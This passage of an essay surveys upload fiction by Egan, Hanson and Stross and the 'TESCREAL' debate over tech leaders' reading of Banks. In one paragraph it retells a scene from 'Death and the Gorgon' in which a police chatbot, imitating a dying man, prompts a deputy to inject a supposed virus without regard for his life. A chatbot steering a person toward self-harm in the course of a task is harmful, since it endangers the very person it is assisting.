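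Hanson explained why in a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2016). He argued that historical fiction misleads readers by making their ancestors seem too modern, and that science fiction misleads them about their descendants in the same way. Caplan answered that Hanson exaggerates how much people have changed.

Egan's account of his own methods supports Hanson. He told Russell Blackford in 2009 that the characters in his novel *Incandescence* can take any skill from a huge library, but think from moment to moment as people do now. Readers might struggle to relate to the experience of real future minds, he said, but "there's not much point writing a novel based on that premise". Sandberg had suspected this when he read *Diaspora*.

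One critic turned the charge against Hanson. His ems can multiply like image files, but they are still recognisable people with jobs and friends, and the critic thought Hanson had gone to great lengths to keep them that way. Hanson has a partial defence in his long-held argument that people would learn to copy minds well before they learned to redesign them. If so, ems would be human at first, but only until people learned how to redesign them.

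Reviewers disagreed about whether *The Age of Em* was itself science fiction. Caplan, writing again on Econlib, coined the term "hard social science fiction" to praise it, though he found some of its claims anywhere from speculative to insane. A critic in Washington Monthly argued that Hanson's method differed negligibly from that of good science fiction, because both try to think systematically about how things could be otherwise. Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, compared the book to a first novel crowded with ideas its author had been holding for years, and named Egan's *Quarantine* as another example.

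Sandberg also predicted that all later writers of fiction about uploading would have to define their work partly by Hanson's scenario, which he considered the first thorough treatment of what uploading would mean for a society. This slightly undervalues *Permutation City*, which has a computer market, a class system and a lobby for Copies' rights, but no novelist had worked out wages, lending and selection together as Hanson did. If Sandberg is right, forecasters would be influencing novelists. They had probably done so at least once before, since Vinge read drafts of Hanson's 1994 essay nine years before he published "The Cookie Monster".

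### "SF-grade ideas"

Egan was uneasy about some of his admirers. When Blackford suggested that he had become an icon for transhumanists, Egan replied that he didn't feel misunderstood or misrepresented, and that he would disagree with them just as strongly if he had never written a novel on the subject.

Egan complained that many transhumanists no longer distinguished science from what he called "SF-grade ideas". A novelist can use any technology that doesn't obviously break the laws of physics or logic. Egan thought that if a technology passed this test and transhumanists wanted it, many of them assumed it was practical and perhaps coming soon.

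One correspondent had emailed Egan to say it was criminal that every intelligent person in the world wasn't working on uploading. The correspondent claimed that immortal software would have no serious problems and that those who failed to hurry would have the blood of the dead on their hands. Egan called the attitude "stupendously naive". A careful reader of *Permutation City* would at least have asked who would pay for the computers.

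Egan was equally amazed by people who wanted to hand the planet to a benign superintelligent AI as soon as possible, mainly to avoid enslavement by a malign one. The argument is less silly than he made it sound, because if somebody is going to build a superintelligent AI anyway, it matters a great deal who does it first and how. His real objection was to the premise that a program could become that powerful by rewriting itself.

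He took uploading seriously as a long-term possibility. In another 2009 interview, with David Conyers, he said it was perhaps absurd to imagine people travelling between the stars as data in a hundred years. But he thought it equally absurd that humanity might flourish for ten thousand years without either making itself as robust as uploading would or finding something better. He disliked the word "transhuman" because it suggested beings who had become alien and incomprehensible, whereas he expected people to keep wanting much the same things.

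Egan applied the same caution to warnings. In 1998 he told Marisa O'Keeffe that science fiction tends towards alarm and disaster, and he wouldn't want anybody to treat it as a substitute for a debate about the facts. His example was a government that banned transplants from animals because some hack had written a best-seller about pig viruses. A year earlier he had admitted to Farr that fashionable popular science had sometimes misled him. At most, he hoped a few readers might think an issue through some years sooner than they otherwise would have.

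So Durham's prediction that governments will outlaw Copies within forty years has no more authority than the nine peaceful centuries in *Diaspora*. Egan invented both to suit his stories, but readers can check the reasoning behind them.

### *Zendegi*

Egan put his objections into his novel *Zendegi* (2010), set mostly in Iran in the near future. Martin, a main character, wants part of himself to go on helping to raise his son, and a programmer called Nasim tries to train a partial upload from scans of Martin's brain.

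This goal is much more modest than immortality, but the copy would share a weakness with the jewel in "Learning to Be Me", which learned only from what its owner had lived through. A man raising a small boy has never dealt with the same boy at sixteen, so the scans can't record how he would. A partial copy might also lack whatever kept him from losing his temper, and nobody would know until the boy provoked the copy.

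The satire begins with Nate Caplan, a stranger who introduces himself to Nasim by giving his IQ of 160 and offers her half a million dollars to make him the first person she uploads in full. She can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood. The post *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* identifies this as Overcoming Bias, the blog on which Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote.

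Egan also invented a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which promises to build an AI that will design a better AI, and so on, until a godlike being emerges within weeks or even hours. A billionaire gives the project his fortune, hoping this being will make him immortal. He dies disappointed, and the project turns five billion dollars into "padded salaries and empty verbiage". Egan modelled the project on Yudkowsky's organisation, then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

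The reviewer quoted in the post found the satire rather feeble, because Egan was too nice and not a good enough mimic to mock people well, and thought his targets were unlikely to feel much. The reviewer also found it ironic, since Yudkowsky was Egan's biggest fan. A more serious weakness is that the satire attacks the believers' characters. Next to Martin, who is thinking of his son, Nate looks vain and selfish, and he probably is. But vain people can be right about what a scanner will one day do, and a project can waste money on a goal that is possible.

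### "Death and the Gorgon"

Egan returned to the same people in "Death and the Gorgon", which *Asimov's* published at the start of 2024. Beth, a sheriff in a small Colorado town, investigates the destruction of a vault of a hundred frozen heads in an old mine. Many of the dead had won their places through a lottery that a charity called Optimized Giving ran for the terminally ill. The charity is an obvious parody of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Beth comes to suspect that the lottery is a front. The charity recruits dying people as assassins in exchange for cryonic suspension.

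The story has one good argument against people who claim to be protecting the far future. Beth compares them to a child who imagines whirling a rope millions of miles long, so that its far end moves faster than light. The child forgets that a tug on one end doesn't simply carry to the other. Likewise, a donation made today may have little effect on how happy people will be in a trillion years.

It also has a scene about imitation, in which Beth's deputy, Ken, poses as a believer while a police chatbot feeds him lines by predicting what the man he is impersonating would say and do. The charity's agent hands Ken a syringe that supposedly contains a deadly virus and asks him to prove his loyalty. The chatbot predicts that the man would hesitate and then inject himself, so Ken does. The prediction may be accurate, but nobody had asked the chatbot to keep Ken alive, and the man it was imitating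 was already dying.

A reviewer from the circle that Egan was mocking agreed that several of his criticisms were fair. One was that effective altruists had taken money from the huge fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, although most of them knew nothing about the fraud. But the reviewer objected that Egan mostly sneers at their ideas in the story when he ought to refute them, and that an idea doesn't become false because science fiction writers have used it.

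The reviewer also found it odd that Egan, having written *Diaspora*, ended a story by laughing at people who fear powerful AI, since the citizens in that novel could have wiped out the fleshers if they had wanted to. This is a fair point, and Egan's argument that human minds can in principle understand anything doesn't answer it. He can reasonably say that his polises were only fiction. But then he needs another reason to think that fast artificial minds would be harmless, or that nobody will ever build them, and "Death and the Gorgon" doesn't offer one.

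### What Stross says *Accelerando* was about

Stross, unlike Egan, thinks people misread the books. In a November 2023 remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, he said that rich men in the technology business had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map". He added that writers like him were entertainers, not futurists, and that they invent a terrible machine because it makes a good setting for a detective story, without expecting a billionaire to build it.

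Two years later he told AFP that he had written *Accelerando* while close to a nervous breakdown, as an overworked programmer at an internet start-up that was growing exponentially. He had been trying to capture the future shock he was living with. He now regarded the beliefs he had drawn on as a religion that bright, technically minded former Christians had put together without noticing. Christianity takes ideas from many sources, he said, and they were doing the same with ideas about technology.

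Stross had already conceded part of this charge in 2001, when Steve Stirling made much the same one, so his later position is more a change of emphasis than a change of mind. He answered Stirling by setting out the argument step by step. That is still a good answer, because a belief can resemble a religion and also have a sound argument behind it.

Stross also told AFP that Kurzweil had "strip-mined" the Extropians list for his books, but he gave no examples. If Stross is right, both authors would have been drawing on the same conversations, which may explain why John Walker thought *Accelerando* had the plot of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

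In May 2026, posting as cstross in an online discussion, he told readers never to let anyone call the novel optimistic about technology or favourable to AI. He wrote that by the end the whole human species is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". One reader replied that the novel's Wikipedia article alone had brought on an existential crisis.

This is hard to reconcile with the last chapter, in which the Macxes and their neighbours are still alive and arguing. It is easier if uploaded or rebuilt people don't count as surviving humans. But then Stross would be agreeing with Ellen in *The Cassini Division*, and most of his characters would have died long before the planets were destroyed. Hanson's rule of judging a book by what is on the page seems right here, and *Accelerando* treats Amber as a person throughout.

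Stross's memory of the book's history is also a little unreliable. In the same post he said that he wrote "Lobsters" in 1998 and that *Asimov's* published it in 2002, but the magazine published it in 2001. The 1998 date may be wrong too, because the lobster experiment that the story resembles didn't reach the Extropians list until November 1999.

He added that it had been obvious in the late 1990s where things were heading. That is hard to reconcile with his claim to be just an entertainer, because a writer who says he saw what was coming is asking for some credit as a forecaster. Readers weren't stupid to take his forecast seriously, though they may have been wrong to like it.

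According to AFP, Stross is now writing about a far future in which people fight holy wars over who will make the rules in an upload heaven that nobody has built. He wondered what would happen if there were no Singularity but everybody believed in it.

### Whether the billionaires misread

In comments to AFP, Stross called these beliefs TESCREAL, a term from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argued in 2024 that these ideas drive the race to build human-level AI, and traced them to the eugenics movement.

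In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, Boucher and McAvan (2026) combined the label with Stross's remark about the road map. They asked why so many libertarian billionaires admire Iain Banks, a socialist. Elon Musk has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, and named a company after one of the Culture novels. Mark Zuckerberg picked another for his reading list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called the series the best picture of life after human-level AI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cited it in an essay on the good AI could do.

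Boucher and McAvan think these readers miss the irony. The Culture is tolerant and rich, but its secret service, Special Circumstances, lies, sabotages and kills to get good results. Somebody who takes this at face value can use it to excuse almost any hardship now in return for abundance later.

Boucher and McAvan make a good case that these men like Banks, but a much weaker case that the men have misread him. By their own account, Banks clearly preferred the Culture to its enemies, so a billionaire who would like to live there agrees with him. They also don't name a decision that would have gone differently if the person making it had read something else. They say that fiction doesn't strictly determine what technologists do, but supplies ready-made images for justifying their plans. That is plausible, but technologists can usually find a justification without a novel.

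Their evidence also has little to do with the upload stories. The billionaires' favourites they list are mostly by Banks, Heinlein, Asimov, Tolkien, Kim Stanley Robinson and Neal Stephenson. Egan, MacLeod and Vinge aren't on the list, and Stross appears only as a critic. Readers who wrote about upload fiction in detail tended to notice its warnings. Yudkowsky found Peer more horrifying than Egan perhaps intended, and Hanson read MacLeod's villains as a portrait of himself and his friends.

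The argument concerns uploads mainly because there could be so many of them. Boucher and McAvan object to Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives, against 10<sup>43</sup> human ones. That is a million billion uploads for every human being, so anyone who simply adds up lives will care about almost nothing but uploads. But the larger figure matters only if uploads have inner lives. If Penrose was right that a simulated brain feels nothing, no digital lives are worth protecting. The question is unsettled, so it would be rash to sacrifice living people for the sake of the larger figure.

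In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan attacks the label itself, arguing that people who share some assumptions don't therefore share a creed. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI but have no wish to become posthuman. Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders see what opponents have in common, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats share. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that AI will shape the future and that minds descended from humanity should spread among the stars.

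Brennan also found the comparison with religion unconvincing. Atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and there is nothing sinister about it. Brennan thought the real dispute was over facts. Whether people put AI ahead of climate change depends on whether they expect it to threaten human survival within thirty years, regardless of what they believe about heaven.

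Brennan has the stronger argument about the label. Boucher and McAvan need it to connect Musk's taste in novels with Bostrom's calculations, but someone can enjoy Banks's novels without accepting Bostrom's claims. Brennan doesn't discuss fiction, however, and the worry that people treat stories as plans doesn't depend on the label. Egan expressed that worry in 2009, years before anyone coined the word, and he had an email showing that it applied to at least one reader.

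### Brain emulation in 2026

By late 2026 nobody had uploaded a person. According to Koene's 2025 account, researchers had not yet turned even the wiring diagrams of worms and flies into working emulations. Egan told O'Keeffe in 1998 that even after computers became powerful enough to run a copy of a human being, it might take fifty more years to learn how to scan one. He expected conscious software to come first. Whether any software is conscious remains in dispute, but AI systems that are not copies of anyone's brain already do much of the research at the leading AI laboratories. Hanson had assumed in his 1994 essay that uploads would arrive before machines that could do such work.
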